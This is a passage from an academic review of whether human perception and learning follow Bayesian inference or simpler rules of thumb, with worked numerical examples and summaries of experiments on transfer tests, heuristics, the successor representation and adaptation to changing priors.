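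A lifetime of experience with a kind of uncertainty may help people more than a few hundred trials. Lin and colleagues point out that people have transferred successfully in studies that varied the contrast of an image, and propose repeating the coin task with a natural kind of visual noise, such as changes in luminance. Scattered dots are unusual because each dot is perfectly clear, and people are uncertain about what the dots indicate about something hidden. In the experiments by Barthelmé and Mamassian, the noise affected how well people could see the stimulus itself, and people had a reliable sense of their own uncertainty.

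Instructions also help, judging by the octopus task and Sato and Kording's results, but they aren't enough. In their first experiment, Lin and colleagues told all participants that one thrower was more accurate than the other, and people still adjusted only about half as much as predicted.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different criteria. Most people in the coin task would pass a test that only required their weights to move in the right direction, but many of them would fail one that required the full Bayesian change. It is hard to say how much displaying the prior helps because Acerbi and colleagues measured success by the chance of finding the target rather than by a transfer score. A cleaner comparison would randomly assign people to learn or be shown the same prior, give both groups the same new cue, and score them the same way.

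## Does failing a transfer test show that a system is not Bayesian?

People in the coin task made about half the adjustment that their own behaviour in training implied, which would count as a failure by a strict standard. But not using Bayes' rule is only one reason a system might fail a transfer test. It might also have wrong beliefs, make random errors, use an approximation, or not realise that anything has changed.

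A failure is still evidence that a system is not Bayesian. In the earlier illustration, a Bayesian system passed with probability 0.8 and a look-up table with probability 0.05, so they fail with probabilities 0.2 and 0.95. After a failure, someone who began with even odds should be only 17% confident that the system is Bayesian. If the test is so badly designed that a Bayesian system passes only 30% of the time, that figure rises to 42%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the experimenter has ruled out other causes of failure.

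### Wrong beliefs about a new cue

If people learned the wrong variances in training, their training weights reflect this, and the transfer score allows for it. A wrong belief about a cue that first appears in the test is harder to detect. Suppose the experimenter with the blue and green targets (prior SDs of 2 and 6 cm) introduces a very blurred cue with an SD of 8 cm. The correct cue weights are 0.06 for blue and 0.36 for green. Someone who thinks the SD is only 5 cm will use 0.14 and 0.59, and will seem to have adjusted far too little.

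Testing the new cue with both priors can distinguish a wrong belief about the cue from a departure from Bayes' rule. The prior variance is nine times as large for green as for blue, so under Bayes' rule the ratio w/(1 − w) should also be nine times as large, whatever the person believes about the cue. The weights 0.14 and 0.59 meet this condition. If the person instead subtracted 0.15 from both of their weights for the SD 4 cue, the new weights would be 0.05 and 0.54, and the ratio would be 22 times as large for green.

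### Noisy calculation and approximation

Random errors in the calculation scatter the answers to problem (a), but the average answer stays correct if the errors fall equally often on either side of it. Such errors therefore can't explain why people in the octopus task gave the dots too much weight on average. In a task with only two possible answers, however, random errors produce wrong choices, which can look like the result of a bad rule.

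Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, tried to separate noisy inference from non-Bayesian rules. They showed 30 people displays of four tilted ellipses and asked whether one was a target. Targets leaned clockwise on average and distractors leaned counterclockwise, but the two distributions of tilt usually overlapped. Some displays lasted only 67 milliseconds. These mixed long, thin ellipses, whose tilt is easy to see, with rounder ones.

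A Bayesian should give the clearer ellipses more weight. Suppose targets lean 5° clockwise, distractors lean 5° counterclockwise, and one ellipse appears to lean 5° clockwise. If the visual noise has an SD of 5°, this reading is about 7 times as probable for a target as for a distractor. If the SD is 2.5°, it is about 3,000 times as probable. The optimal observer averages these ratios across the four ellipses and reports a target if the average is above 1. A simpler rule is to report a target whenever the most clockwise reading passes a fixed limit, however unclear that ellipse was.

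Stengård and van den Berg compared four Bayesian models with ten models based on five simpler rules. Half the models calculated exactly, and the other half added random error to the quantity that determines the decision. They had measured each person's visual noise in a separate task with single ellipses, and they used the results to constrain the Bayesian models but not the simpler rules, which therefore had more freedom to fit the data.

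On average, people's ability to tell the two kinds of display apart was 18.1% below the optimum. For the brief displays, a Bayesian model with errors in its calculation fitted best. Every other model was at least 19.6 points worse on the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A model 10 points behind the best is considered to have no support. When people had unlimited time, the error-prone versions of the Bayesian model and the most-clockwise rule fitted about equally well. These displays contained only equally clear ellipses, for which the two rules make almost the same choices.

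The study shows that people can fall well short of the optimum and still behave more like a Bayesian than like someone using one of these rules. But none of the five rules takes account of how clear each ellipse is, so the comparison doesn't rule out a heuristic that does. The study also didn't test transfer, because people got feedback on every trial.

Even if the Bayesian model is right, researchers cannot tell from the data what went wrong in the calculation. Stengård and van den Berg simulated a million trials with four faults, including random noise in the calculation and an overestimate of how much the tilts varied, and found that all four produced similar errors. They suggest collecting richer data, such as confidence ratings, to tell the faults apart.

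They also tested a particular approximation, in which the observer draws a few samples from the posterior and chooses the majority answer. If a target has a posterior probability of 0.7, the observer answers "target" 70% of the time with one sample and 78% with three. This model fitted 20.6 points better than exact Bayesian inference but 20.3 points worse than the model with general errors, so sampling may explain some of the shortfall but not all of it.

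One way to check whether people are approximating by sampling is to give them more time, since extra samples should bring their answers closer to the exact ones. If they are using amortised inference, their answers should instead get worse as the test moves further from the range they practised, which is roughly what Lin and colleagues found with scattered splashes. Some of these approximations would count as Bayesian only in the broad sense.

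### Not knowing that anything has changed

Suppose that a system doing problem (a) has learned a prior with an SD of 2 cm. The experimenter then switches to an SD of 4 cm without saying so. The system knows that such a switch is possible but gives odds of only 1 to 99 that it has happened. The natural logarithm of these odds is −4.6. Each target that the system sees then adds

evidence for the switch = ln(2/4) + (position² ÷ 2) × (1/4 − 1/16)

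| Distance of the target from the centre | Evidence for the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | −0.69 |
| 2.7 cm | 0 |
| 4 cm | 0.81 |
| 6 cm | 2.68 |
| 8 cm | 5.31 |

Under the new distribution, the squared position averages 16, so each target adds 0.81 on average, and the system needs about six targets (4.6/0.81) to reach even odds. The number can vary a lot. About half of the new targets land within 2.7 cm of the centre and count slightly against a switch, but a single target at 8 cm is enough to make the switch more probable than not.

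Suppose the first trial after the switch has a sharp cue (SD 2 cm) with a reading of 5 cm. This reading raises the probability of a switch from 1% to only 1.6%, so the system answers 2.52 cm. An experimenter who knows about the switch would expect 4 cm and would calculate a transfer score of about 0.02, even though the system made the best use of the information it had. Given that information, the prior had probably not changed, so moving straight to the new cue weight of 0.8 would have raised the system's expected squared error by 34%.

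Removing feedback makes the test cleaner in other ways but makes this problem worse. If the system sees only cues and never the targets, it needs about 16 readings from sharp cues to reach even odds, or about 70 from blurred ones (SD 4 cm). It is also harder to notice that the prior has narrowed from an SD of 4 cm to 2 cm than to notice the opposite change, taking about 14 targets instead of six. This fits evidence cited by Kiryakova and colleagues that people are slower to learn that a prior has become narrower.

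The simplest check is to tell participants about the change. Such instructions helped Sato and Kording's participants, but people in the coin task knew that the throwers differed and still adjusted too little, so a lack of warning is a poor explanation for that result. An experimenter can also vary how often changes happen, since a Bayesian who expects frequent changes should adapt sooner. In *Sensorimotor priors in nonstationary environments*, Narain, van Beers and colleagues (2012) examined whether people rely on a prior differently after recent changes in variance, and noted that most earlier work had used largely stable priors.

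### A prior that changed with the task

In *Policies or Knowledge*, Chambers, Fernandes and Kording tested whether people who learn a prior in a movement task can use it in a perceptual task. Participants first estimated the positions of hidden targets and learned where the targets tended to be. They then saw the same kind of stimuli but had to compare the positions of two hidden targets. Chambers and colleagues used a model and simulations to infer the prior behind people's responses in each task.

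People learned the prior in the movement task, but the prior inferred from their comparisons was consistently broader. *Policies or knowledge*, the published version, interprets this as a sign that people had mostly learned policies, which map internal states to actions, rather than knowledge they could use in any task.

Researchers have to infer the prior in a comparison task indirectly. According to *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, the two stimuli should differ in reliability. Suppose one target has a sharp cue and the other a blurred one. With a prior SD of 2 cm, a Bayesian would judge a sharp reading of 2 cm and a blurred reading of 5 cm to be equally far out, since both lead to an estimate of 1 cm. With a prior SD of 4 cm, the sharp reading would have to be 3.1 cm to match the blurred reading of 5 cm. Someone who ignored the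 prior and just compared the cues would match it with a sharp reading of 5 cm, and would therefore seem to have an extremely broad prior.

A wrong belief about the prior cannot explain the difference between the tasks, because the same belief should affect both. Approximate inference could explain it. Acuna, Berniker and colleagues (2015), in *Using psychophysics to ask if the brain samples or maximizes*, point out that whether thresholds in a comparison task measure sensory precision accurately depends on how people make their decisions. If a person compares one random sample from each posterior, the sampling adds noise to their choices. A researcher who assumes that the person compares MAP estimates will attribute that noise to the cues. With the sharp and blurred cues above, the researcher would infer a prior SD of 6.6 cm when it was really 2 cm. But Acuna and colleagues gave people both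 a comparison task and an estimation task and found strong evidence that people use MAP estimates, which makes this explanation less likely.

Participants may also have doubted that the targets still followed the old distribution after the task changed. Someone who gives a 70% chance to the old SD of 2 cm and a 30% chance to a new SD of 6 cm has a combined prior with an SD of 3.7 cm. Such doubt would produce a broader prior, like the one Chambers and colleagues found, without any departure from Bayes' rule.

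A study of eye movements makes this doubt a less convincing explanation, at least for a similar kind of transfer. In *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning* (2021), people learned where a hidden target tended to be, responding by looking either towards it or the opposite way. When they switched to the other response, their performance fell almost to a beginner's level, even though they knew the target location was the same. People learned at about the same speed with either response, so a difference in how hard the responses were to learn can't alone explain the drop.

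Priors seem to depend partly on how people respond. *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple prior distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Roach and colleagues in which people had to learn separate priors for short and long durations. People who pressed a key for both durations initially learned a single prior covering both, and needed about a thousand trials to separate the two. People who pressed a key for one and spoke for the other learned both priors quickly.

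This supports Chambers and colleagues' claim that people don't fully share a prior between tasks, but it doesn't show that people store policies. A system could keep one prior for pointing and another for comparing, and use Bayes' rule with each. It would fail to transfer between the tasks but could still respond correctly to a new cue within either. A person with only a pointing policy might pass the test between tasks by imagining where they would point for each target and comparing the two places. Changing the cue within one task is therefore a better way to tell a stored policy from a stored prior.

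### The cost of explaining failures away

If every failure can be due to a wrong belief, a noisy calculation or an unnoticed change, no result can count against the Bayesian account. Transfer tests were meant to reduce this model indeterminacy. In *No evidence for a difference in Bayesian reasoning*, Negen (2024) gives the example of the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Researchers once treated it as a clear case of anti-Bayesian behaviour, but it now has a Bayesian explanation. Negen concludes that Bayesian reasoning is arguably "more of a post-hoc description than a predictive theory" of human perception and cognition.

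If a Bayesian hypothesis is flexible enough to explain away failures, a pass is weaker evidence for it. Suppose that passing the test with the green target and blurred cue requires a weight within 0.05 of 0.69. A Bayesian hypothesis with fixed assumptions might give a pass a probability of 0.8. A hypothesis that allows any prior and any noise might spread its predictions evenly between 0 and 1, which would give a pass a probability of only 0.1. The look-up table passes with probability 0.05, so a pass favours the fixed hypothesis over the table by 16 to 1, but the flexible hypothesis over the table by only 2 to 1.

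Measuring a person's noise and beliefs separately limits this flexibility. When Stengård and van den Berg removed the constraints on their Bayesian models, the estimated shortfall from the optimum dropped from 18.1% to 11.7%. The models now explained many errors as guesses due to lapses of attention. The estimated share of trials with such guesses rose from 3.7% to 13.7% and was over half for some people, which Stengård and van den Berg consider unrealistic.

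Researchers can also test an explanation for a failure by fixing a prediction beforehand. In some earlier experiments, people failed to use a prior when they had to remember places after a change of viewpoint. One proposed explanation was that people reason in a Bayesian way mainly about positions relative to their own body, and much less about positions relative to landmarks. Negen preregistered this prediction and tested it in three experiments.

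In the first, 75 people saw a target on a disc, which then spun under a cover, and they had to click on the target's new position. For one group, targets tended to end up in a particular part of the screen. For another, they tended to be at a particular angle from a line on the disc, and for a third there was no pattern. Negen analysed only eight trials, which were identical for all three groups, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they had learned on the other trials. The prediction was that only the first group would shift their clicks towards the part of the screen where their targets usually ended up.

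Negen found no difference between the screen and disc groups, or between the corresponding groups in the other two experiments, which tested combining cues and unequal penalties. With 25 people per group, the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.71 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. Still, the proposed excuse was testable, and its prediction failed. Negen suggests that the earlier tasks may have been more complex and harder on memory.

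The same approach works for a failed transfer test. Someone who thinks people failed because they didn't notice the change should predict, before rerunning the test, that announcing the change will raise the transfer score to about 1. If the score rises only to 0.5, the lack of an announcement explains at most part of the failure.

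## Which simpler rules pass transfer tests?

Several rules of thumb can pass transfer tests, but each works only for certain changes. An experimenter who knows which change makes a rule fail can include that change in the test.

### Adding up the effects of prior and cue

In the withheld-pair example, the practised weights are 0.5 for blue targets with sharp cues, 0.2 for blue targets with blurred cues and 0.9 for green targets with sharp cues. The simplest guess for green targets with blurred cues is that blurring lowers the green weight by as much as it lowered the blue one:

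0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6

With ten test trials, an experimenter can barely distinguish the additive prediction from the Bayesian weight of 0.69. The two are even harder to separate because the experimenter also has to measure the three training weights. If each of those has a standard error of 0.04, the additive prediction has a standard error of about 0.07.

The choice of priors and cues can make the gap much larger or remove it altogether.

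| Prior SDs (blue, green) | Cue SDs (sharp, blurred) | Practised weights | Additive guess | Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 cm | 2 and 4 cm | 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 4 cm | 2 and 4 cm | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 6 cm | 2 and 12 cm | 0.5, 0.03, 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.2 |

With prior SDs of 2 and 4 cm, the test cannot distinguish the two rules, because both predict a weight of 0.5 for the blurred green cue. For a Bayesian, switching to green multiplies the ratio w/(1 − w) by four and blurring divides it by four. Under the additive rule, the two changes add 0.3 and subtract 0.3. With a very blurred cue, the predictions are far apart. Blurring then lowers the blue weight by 0.47, to almost zero, and the additive rule predicts the same drop for green, whereas a Bayesian's green weight should fall by 0.7.

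The additive rule needs three practised pairs to make a prediction. Sato and Kording's participants had practised three of the four, so they could have used this rule to change their weights for the returning cue. Participants in Lin and colleagues' first coin experiment had practised only two pairs, with no thrower or type of splash in common, so the rule makes no prediction there.

### Filling the gaps in a table

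A look-up table can handle cues it has no entry for if the system interpolates smoothly between its entries. In problem (a), a straight line between the weights for cue SDs of 2 and 4 cm comes close to the Bayesian weight for 3 cm. If the system has also practised with the 3 cm cue, straight lines between the three entries stay within 0.02 of the Bayesian weights. No realistic experiment could detect an error that small, so tests inside the practised range cannot distinguish a table with enough entries from Bayes' rule.

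Outside the practised range, the straight line soon goes badly wrong. But how a table behaves there depends on which quantity it stores. The formula for the cue weight can be rearranged as

1/w = 1 + cue variance ÷ prior variance

which is a straight line when plotted against the cue variance. Suppose that a system stores 1/w instead of w. Its entries are 2 for a cue variance of 4, and 5 for a cue variance of 16. A line through these two points reaches 17 at a variance of 64, which is a cue SD of 8 cm. The weight is then 1/17, or 0.06, exactly the Bayesian value. So a system that extrapolates correctly could still be using a table. A new prior would expose it, because the slope of its line fits only the old one.

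It is also hard to say what lies outside a person's practised range. Lin and colleagues describe a hypothesis that people's ability to handle new situations is largely an illusion, because evolution and a lifetime of experience have filled the table with so many entries that almost anything a person meets falls between them. If so, people should adapt almost perfectly to a new level of contrast, for example, but poorly to a new and unusual kind of noise. Successful transfer with a natural kind of uncertainty would then show only that the table is large.

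### Weighting by a measure of uncertainty

The uncertainty heuristic that Lippl and colleagues describe is harder to distinguish from Bayes' rule. It gives the cue a weight of 1/(1 + a), where a grows as the cue looks less reliable, and gives the remaining weight to the usual position. If the prior stays the same and a rises in proportion to the cue's variance, changing the cue's reliability will not distinguish the two rules, inside or outside the practised range.

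The rule gives the right weights only if it measures uncertainty correctly. Suppose that a person's a is 1 for a cue SD of 2 cm but grows in proportion to the SD instead of the variance. For a cue SD of 4 cm, a is then 2 and the weight is 0.33 instead of 0.2. This person gives the blurrier cue less weight, but still too much. An experimenter who checks only the direction of the change will miss the error.

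The simplest version of the rule, in which a depends only on the cue, fails when the prior changes. If the prior SD rises from 2 to 6 cm, the weight for a sharp cue should rise from 0.5 to 0.9, but the rule keeps it at 0.5. Adding one adjustable number for each colour fixes this. Suppose that practice with green targets and sharp cues teaches the system to use a weight of 0.9, which means that a is 1/9. Blurring the cue multiplied a by four for blue targets. If it does the same for green ones, a becomes 4/9 and the weight becomes 9/13, or 0.69, which is exactly what the system needs to pass the withheld-pair test. The added number affects the weight as a prior variance would, although the system may have learned only that sharp cues are especially trustworthy for green targets.

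A prior with a different shape is a better test. Suppose targets always appear very close to −3 cm or +3 cm, equally often, and a cue with an SD of 2 cm gives a reading of 1 cm. The target has an 82% chance of being on the right, so a Bayesian who wants to hit it points near +3 cm. The heuristic mixes the average position, 0 cm, with the cue, 1 cm, so whatever the value of a, it points between 0 and 1 cm, where no target ever appears. When Acerbi and colleagues displayed two-peaked priors on the screen, people tended to point at one peak or the other, so the heuristic does not describe them.

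The heuristic also does not estimate the remaining uncertainty, which the cue weight alone does not determine. A MAP estimate has the same limitation. Lippl and colleagues exclude MAP estimates from their definition of a probabilistic representation because each is a single value rather than a range.

### A fixed shift towards the better-paid answer

When one answer pays more, a person can favour it by a fixed amount. In problem (b), with a noise SD of 1 and equally probable states, the best cut-off moves by 0.35 for every doubling of the payoff for A, because it depends on the logarithm of the payoff ratio. Someone who moves the cut-off by 0.35 per doubling will use the best cut-off for any new payoffs the experimenter announces, without working out the probability of either state.

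The rule fails when the noise changes, since doubling the noise SD should quadruple the shift. With a double payoff for A, the scores are:

| Noise SD | Cut-off | Average points per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 (best) | 1.283 |
| 1 | −1.39 | 1.166 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 1.064 |
| 2 | −1.39 (best) | 1.095 |

A person who learned the small shift with clear stimuli and applies it to noisy ones loses about 3% of their points. A person who learned the large shift with noisy stimuli and applies it to clear ones loses about 9%, and does worse than someone who ignores the payoffs and keeps the cut-off at 0 (1.262 points). An experimenter who has only people's scores would therefore do better to train them with noisy stimuli and test them with clear ones.

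A person could improve the rule by making the shift proportional to the noise SD. For a noise SD of 2, the cut-off would then be −0.69, still only half the correct distance from zero. The test should therefore check whether the shift quadruples when the noise SD doubles, not only whether it grows. The experiment in which autistic and non-autistic people sorted tilted patterns suggests that people do not use a fixed shift, at least for unequal base rates.

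### A running average of recent cases

A system can also follow a changing prior without representing when or how the prior changes. It keeps a running estimate of how probable A is, and after each trial it moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what has just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

where the outcome is 1 for A and 0 for B, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after an A and falls to 0.48 if a B follows. When the true probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the estimate on average closes a fifth of the remaining gap on every trial, and reaches about 0.74 after ten trials. The drawback is that it never settles. Even after a hundred trials at a constant 0.8, the estimate still fluctuates with an SD of about 0.13.

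In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) compared this rule with several Bayesian models. Eleven people sorted tilted ellipses into two overlapping categories and saw the correct category after each trial. Every 80 to 120 trials, the probability of category A jumped to another of five values ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. Participants knew that it might change, but not how often or between which values. In one version, they pressed a key to choose a category. In the other, they rotated a line to mark their cut-off before the ellipse appeared, so the researchers could track it from trial to trial.

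The ideal Bayesian observer in this task averages over every possible time since the last jump and every possible current probability. Its estimate moves after a jump and then settles. People's cut-offs moved in the right direction after a jump but kept fluctuating while the probability was constant.

The model that fitted best in the main comparison was a running average pulled towards 0.5. With key presses, the average learning rate was 0.17 and people gave their running average a weight of 0.58. With the line, the figures were 0.22 and 0.74. The remaining weight went to the assumption that both categories are equally common. People therefore relied mostly on the last few trials, although the probability changed only about once in a hundred trials. A more flexible Bayesian model, in which people could be wrong about how often the probability jumped and by how much, fitted equally well.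 Norton and colleagues prefer the running average because it is simpler and more biologically plausible. That preference is reasonable, but their data are not enough to choose between the two models.

The running average replaces only part of the Bayesian calculation. In all the versions that Norton and colleagues tested, the observer still converts the estimated probability into the best cut-off, as a Bayesian would. They also tested a cruder rule that doesn't estimate probability and instead moves the cut-off slightly towards the reading that caused each error. Its cut-offs moved too little, so it was not the best model for any participant. The results therefore favour a simple way of learning the prior over the ideal way, but they do not suggest that people use no prior.

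An experimenter could detect a running average by announcing the new probability and then giving no feedback. A Bayesian who believes the announcement would adjust at once, while a running average would stay where it was. The experimenter could also measure how fast people learn. An ideal learner updates quickly when it has reason to think something has changed, then more slowly as evidence accumulates, which a running average with a fixed learning rate cannot do. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* describes an experiment in which 96 people tracked changing quantities. They changed their learning rate after a jump, and their probability estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the ideal estimates.

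The disagreement with Norton and colleagues may come from differences between the tasks. In the ellipse task, people classified a stimulus and had little need to work out when the probability had changed. Norton and colleagues also cite a study by Heilbron and Meyniel in which models with and without a representation of change points made similar predictions. Asking people how confident they were in their estimates helped to tell the models apart.

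### Storing where each choice leads

In tasks with several steps, a method called the successor representation adapts instantly to new rewards without a full model of the task. For each place, it stores how often the learner expects to visit every other place afterwards, usually counting later visits for less. It stores the reward at each place separately. The value of a starting point is then

value = sum over all places of (expected future visits × reward at that place)

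*Reward Bases* derives this from the usual definition of value, which adds up the reward expected now and at each later step. Each term in the sum contains the same list of rewards. Taking that list outside the sum leaves a table of expected future visits, which the learner can build up from experience. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces the idea to Peter Dayan.

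Suppose a maze has two entrances. The left one leads through a red room to chest X, which holds 10 coins. The right one leads through a blue room to chest Y, which holds 1 coin. Three learners have practised in this maze, and all of them choose the left entrance. The first stores only the total reward that has followed each entrance. The second stores the places it expects to visit after each entrance and the contents of each chest. The third has a full model. It stores which room or chest comes next from each place, and works through the whole route each time it chooses.

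The experimenter now changes the maze in one of two ways and lets the learners explore from the coloured rooms, but never from the entrances. Either the chests swap contents, or the doors swap so that the red room leads to Y and the blue room to X. In both cases, the right entrance becomes worth 10 coins and the left one only 1.

| What the learner stores | Value of left and right after the coins swap | Value of left and right after the doors swap |
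|---|---|---|
| Total reward after each entrance | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Places expected after each entrance | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| The next step from each place | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

The successor representation gets the new coins right because it multiplies the same expected visits by the new rewards. It gets the new doors wrong because its entry for the left entrance still contains a visit to chest X, and the learner has to walk through the maze from the entrance again to correct it. In a transfer test, new payoffs are the same kind of change as new rewards. A system that keeps its payoffs separate can therefore respond to new ones immediately, even if it stores its knowledge of the world in a form that it cannot easily revise.

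The method also fails after some changes in reward. Suppose the blue room has a second door, leading to an empty chest Z that the learner has stopped visiting. If the experimenter puts 20 coins in Z, the right entrance becomes the better one. But the entry for that entrance contains only Y, so the entrance's value stays at 1.

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people with problems like these. In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game they learned two sequences of three images, one of which ended in a larger reward. The sequences then restarted from the second image, with the rewards swapped, the last steps swapped, or nothing changed. Participants then said which first image they preferred. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers have traditionally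 taken success after either kind of swap as a sign that people use a full model.

People changed their preferences after both swaps, but more after the rewards changed than after the steps changed. They also answered more slowly when the steps had changed. A full model predicts equal success with the two changes, and a store of total rewards predicts equal failure, so neither explains the difference, and no mixture of them does either. The successor representation alone cannot fully explain the results, because it predicts no adjustment to the new steps. Momennejad and colleagues therefore propose that people combine it with a full model.

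People might simply find new steps harder to learn than new rewards. The second experiment, in which people chose their way through the rooms of a castle, addressed this by including a change like the one involving chest Z. Only the rewards changed, but the successor representation should still fail. Momennejad and colleagues again found the pattern their combined account predicts.

### Energy reserves as a memory

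An animal might not need to calculate anything to track its surroundings, because the state of its body already reflects what they have been like. *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) simulates a forager that has to survive 2,000 time steps, or roughly a winter. In the standard version, an animal that forages as hard as it can finds food on 70% of steps when food is plentiful and 30% when it is scarce, and conditions switch about once every 100 steps. Foraging more brings more food but also more danger from predators, and a fat animal is easier to catch. How hard the animal should forage therefore depends on its reserves and on whether food is currently plentiful, which it cannot observe directly.

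The Bayesian forager tracks the probability that times are good. If it forages at full effort, each find multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each failure by 3/7, with a small correction for the chance that conditions have just switched. Starting from even odds, three finds in a row raise the probability of good times to about 93%.

The other forager responds only to its current energy reserves. A find adds 5 or 6 units of energy, and each step uses up 1. An animal that forages at full intensity therefore gains an average of 2.85 units per step in good times and 0.65 in bad times. Large reserves are a sign that food has recently been plentiful, so the animal can behave as if times are good when it is fat and bad when it is thin.

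In the standard version, this forager's chance of surviving was only 0.04% below the Bayesian forager's, and the difference was under 1% in most of the conditions that Higginson and colleagues tried. It was larger when good and bad spells lasted only about 20 steps and differed greatly in the amount of food, because a fat animal then takes too long to notice that food has become scarce.

Higginson and colleagues also tested the foragers in conditions that switched more or less often than they had evolved to expect. The Bayesian learner and the forager using the reserve-based rule both coped fairly well. Within a certain range, they outlived an animal that always knew the current conditions but was wrong about how long they would last. When expectations were badly wrong, the reserve-based rule did better than Bayesian learning if the real spells were long, and worse if they were short.

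The reserve-based rule is simple for the animal to follow but was harder to find. The researchers had to calculate the best response to every level of reserves in each environment. In nature, selection would have to produce these responses over many generations. The entries in the resulting look-up table reflect how probable good times are at each level of reserves, even though the animal itself represents no probabilities. Because the study is a simulation, it shows that such a rule could work, not that any animal uses it.

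To detect the rule, an experimenter would have to separate an animal's reserves from its experience of finding food, for example by feeding it by hand when food is scarce. A Bayesian animal would learn nothing about the food supply from this, but an animal that relies on its reserves would start to behave as if food were plentiful. Higginson and colleagues suggest altering the hormones that signal hunger and fullness, such as ghrelin and leptin, independently of how much food the animal finds.

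### When people follow the complicated rule

People may not use a simple rule even if it would work. In *A detailed comparison of optimality and simplicity in perceptual decision-making*, Shen and Ma (2016) set out to compare optimal and simple rules within a single task. They argue that most earlier studies could not do this, for instance because the optimal rule was simple or because a simple rule came too close to it. They chose a visual search task in which the optimal rule is complicated and its predictions differ clearly from those of many simple rules.

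The optimal rule described people's choices well, and none of the simple rules did. The optimal rule was still the best description when participants received no feedback, so they cannot have learned it from reward during the experiment. Shen and Ma conclude that people implicitly represent how uncertain their perception is and take account of it. However, several complicated rules that were not optimal fitted as well as the optimal one. The experiment is strong evidence against the simple rules they tested, but weaker evidence that people use any particular calculation.

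A more recent search experiment had the opposite result. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) showed four people 19 patches of visual noise for a quarter of a second. One patch might contain a small target, and participants had to click on it or report that there was none. In separate trials, Zhang and Geisler had told people where to look and measured how well they could see the target at each place. People saw it best in the centre of gaze and worst at the edge.

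The optimal rule multiplies the signal from each place by how visible the target is there, corrects for that visibility, and adds the logarithm of the prior probability that the target is there. Zhang and Geisler think it implausible that anyone learns 19 visibilities and 19 priors during an experiment. When they replaced the real visibilities in simulations with a single value for all 19 places, accuracy barely changed. The same simplified rule also stayed close to optimal accuracy whether the target's visibility fell off steeply or gently away from the centre.

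This fixed rule is a problem for transfer tests because changing the reliability of the evidence, one of the standard tests, would barely hurt its performance here. However, the rule depends on early vision to adjust each signal for local brightness and contrast, so the system as a whole partly accounts for reliability before deciding.

A heuristic model with a crude, fixed pattern of visibility fit the four participants' data far better than the optimal model did, by about 550 points on the Akaike Information Criterion. Some of this advantage probably arose because the heuristic model also allowed for people's tendency to neglect the centre of gaze and for noise shared between neighbouring places, while the optimal model did not.

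The two experiments can be reconciled if people use a simple rule when doing so barely hurts their performance and a more complicated one when a simple rule would fail. But the result also depends on the task and on which rules the researchers compare. Zhang and colleagues, whose participants misjudged their own peripheral vision, warn that apparently optimal search may be "a lucky coincidence of a heuristic rule and experimental conditions". To test for this, researchers have to look for conditions in which the heuristic and the optimal rule predict different behavior, as Shen and Ma did.

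### Heuristics as Bayesian inference

Heuristics and Bayesian inference are less clearly distinct than they seem. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) studies two well-known rules for choosing between options using several clues. For example, someone might guess which of two cities is larger from whether each has an airport or a university. Tallying counts the clues in favour of each city, giving them all equal weight. Take-the-best uses only the most trustworthy clue that distinguishes the two cities.

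Parpart and colleagues proved that both rules are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of an infinitely strong prior. A simplified version of tallying shows how this works. Suppose that a person's experience suggests that the airport deserves a weight of 0.8 and the university a weight of 0.2, but that their prior says both deserve 0.5. If the experience consists of n cases and the prior counts for as much as k cases, the weight on the airport is

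(n × 0.8 + k × 0.5) ÷ (n + k)

With no prior (k = 0), the weight is 0.8 and the person relies entirely on experience. With 10 cases of each (k = 10), it is 0.65. As k grows without limit, the weight approaches 0.5, which is tallying, however much experience the person has.

Bayesian models with priors of intermediate strength lie between these extremes. In simulations by Parpart and colleagues, they made better predictions than the heuristics at one end or ordinary regression, a standard statistical method that uses all the clues, at the other. The researchers conclude that it is better to give a weak clue little weight than to ignore it, and that heuristics often succeed because they act like strong priors that roughly match the world, not because ignoring information is useful in itself.

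At Marr's first level, then, a heuristic and a Bayesian model need not be rivals, since the heuristic may be a Bayesian model with an unusual prior. The weighting rule with *a* can also be written as a Bayesian model, and it needs only an ordinary prior. Norton and colleagues similarly say that one can regard the running average as a simpler explanation of behaviour that would otherwise require a Bayesian with largely mistaken beliefs.

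Tallying and Bayesian inference still differ as algorithms, because a person who counts clues does not multiply a prior by a likelihood. Given enough experience, behaviour can also distinguish tallying from Bayesian inference with a strong but finite prior. In the example, a person whose prior is worth 10 cases should have moved the weight on the airport from 0.65 to 0.77 after seeing 90 cases, while a person who tallies will still be at 0.5. This test compares a heuristic with a particular Bayesian model, so the experimenter has to specify the strength of that model's prior in advance.

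## Which transfer tests can tell probability from a rule of thumb?

An experimenter can detect the weighting rule with *a* by choosing a prior whose effects the rule cannot reproduce, such as one with two peaks. Lippl and colleagues propose a more general test called probabilistic transfer. The experimenter uses one task to infer the distribution a person seems to have in mind, then uses that distribution to predict the person's behaviour in a second task, at levels of uncertainty the person has not practised there.

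### From opting out to unequal rewards

In one experiment that Lippl and colleagues suggest, people look at a striped pattern (a grating) and judge whether an arrow is rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from the stripes. Low contrast or added visual noise can make the stripes hard to see. A correct answer earns a reward, but people can opt out and take a smaller, certain one.

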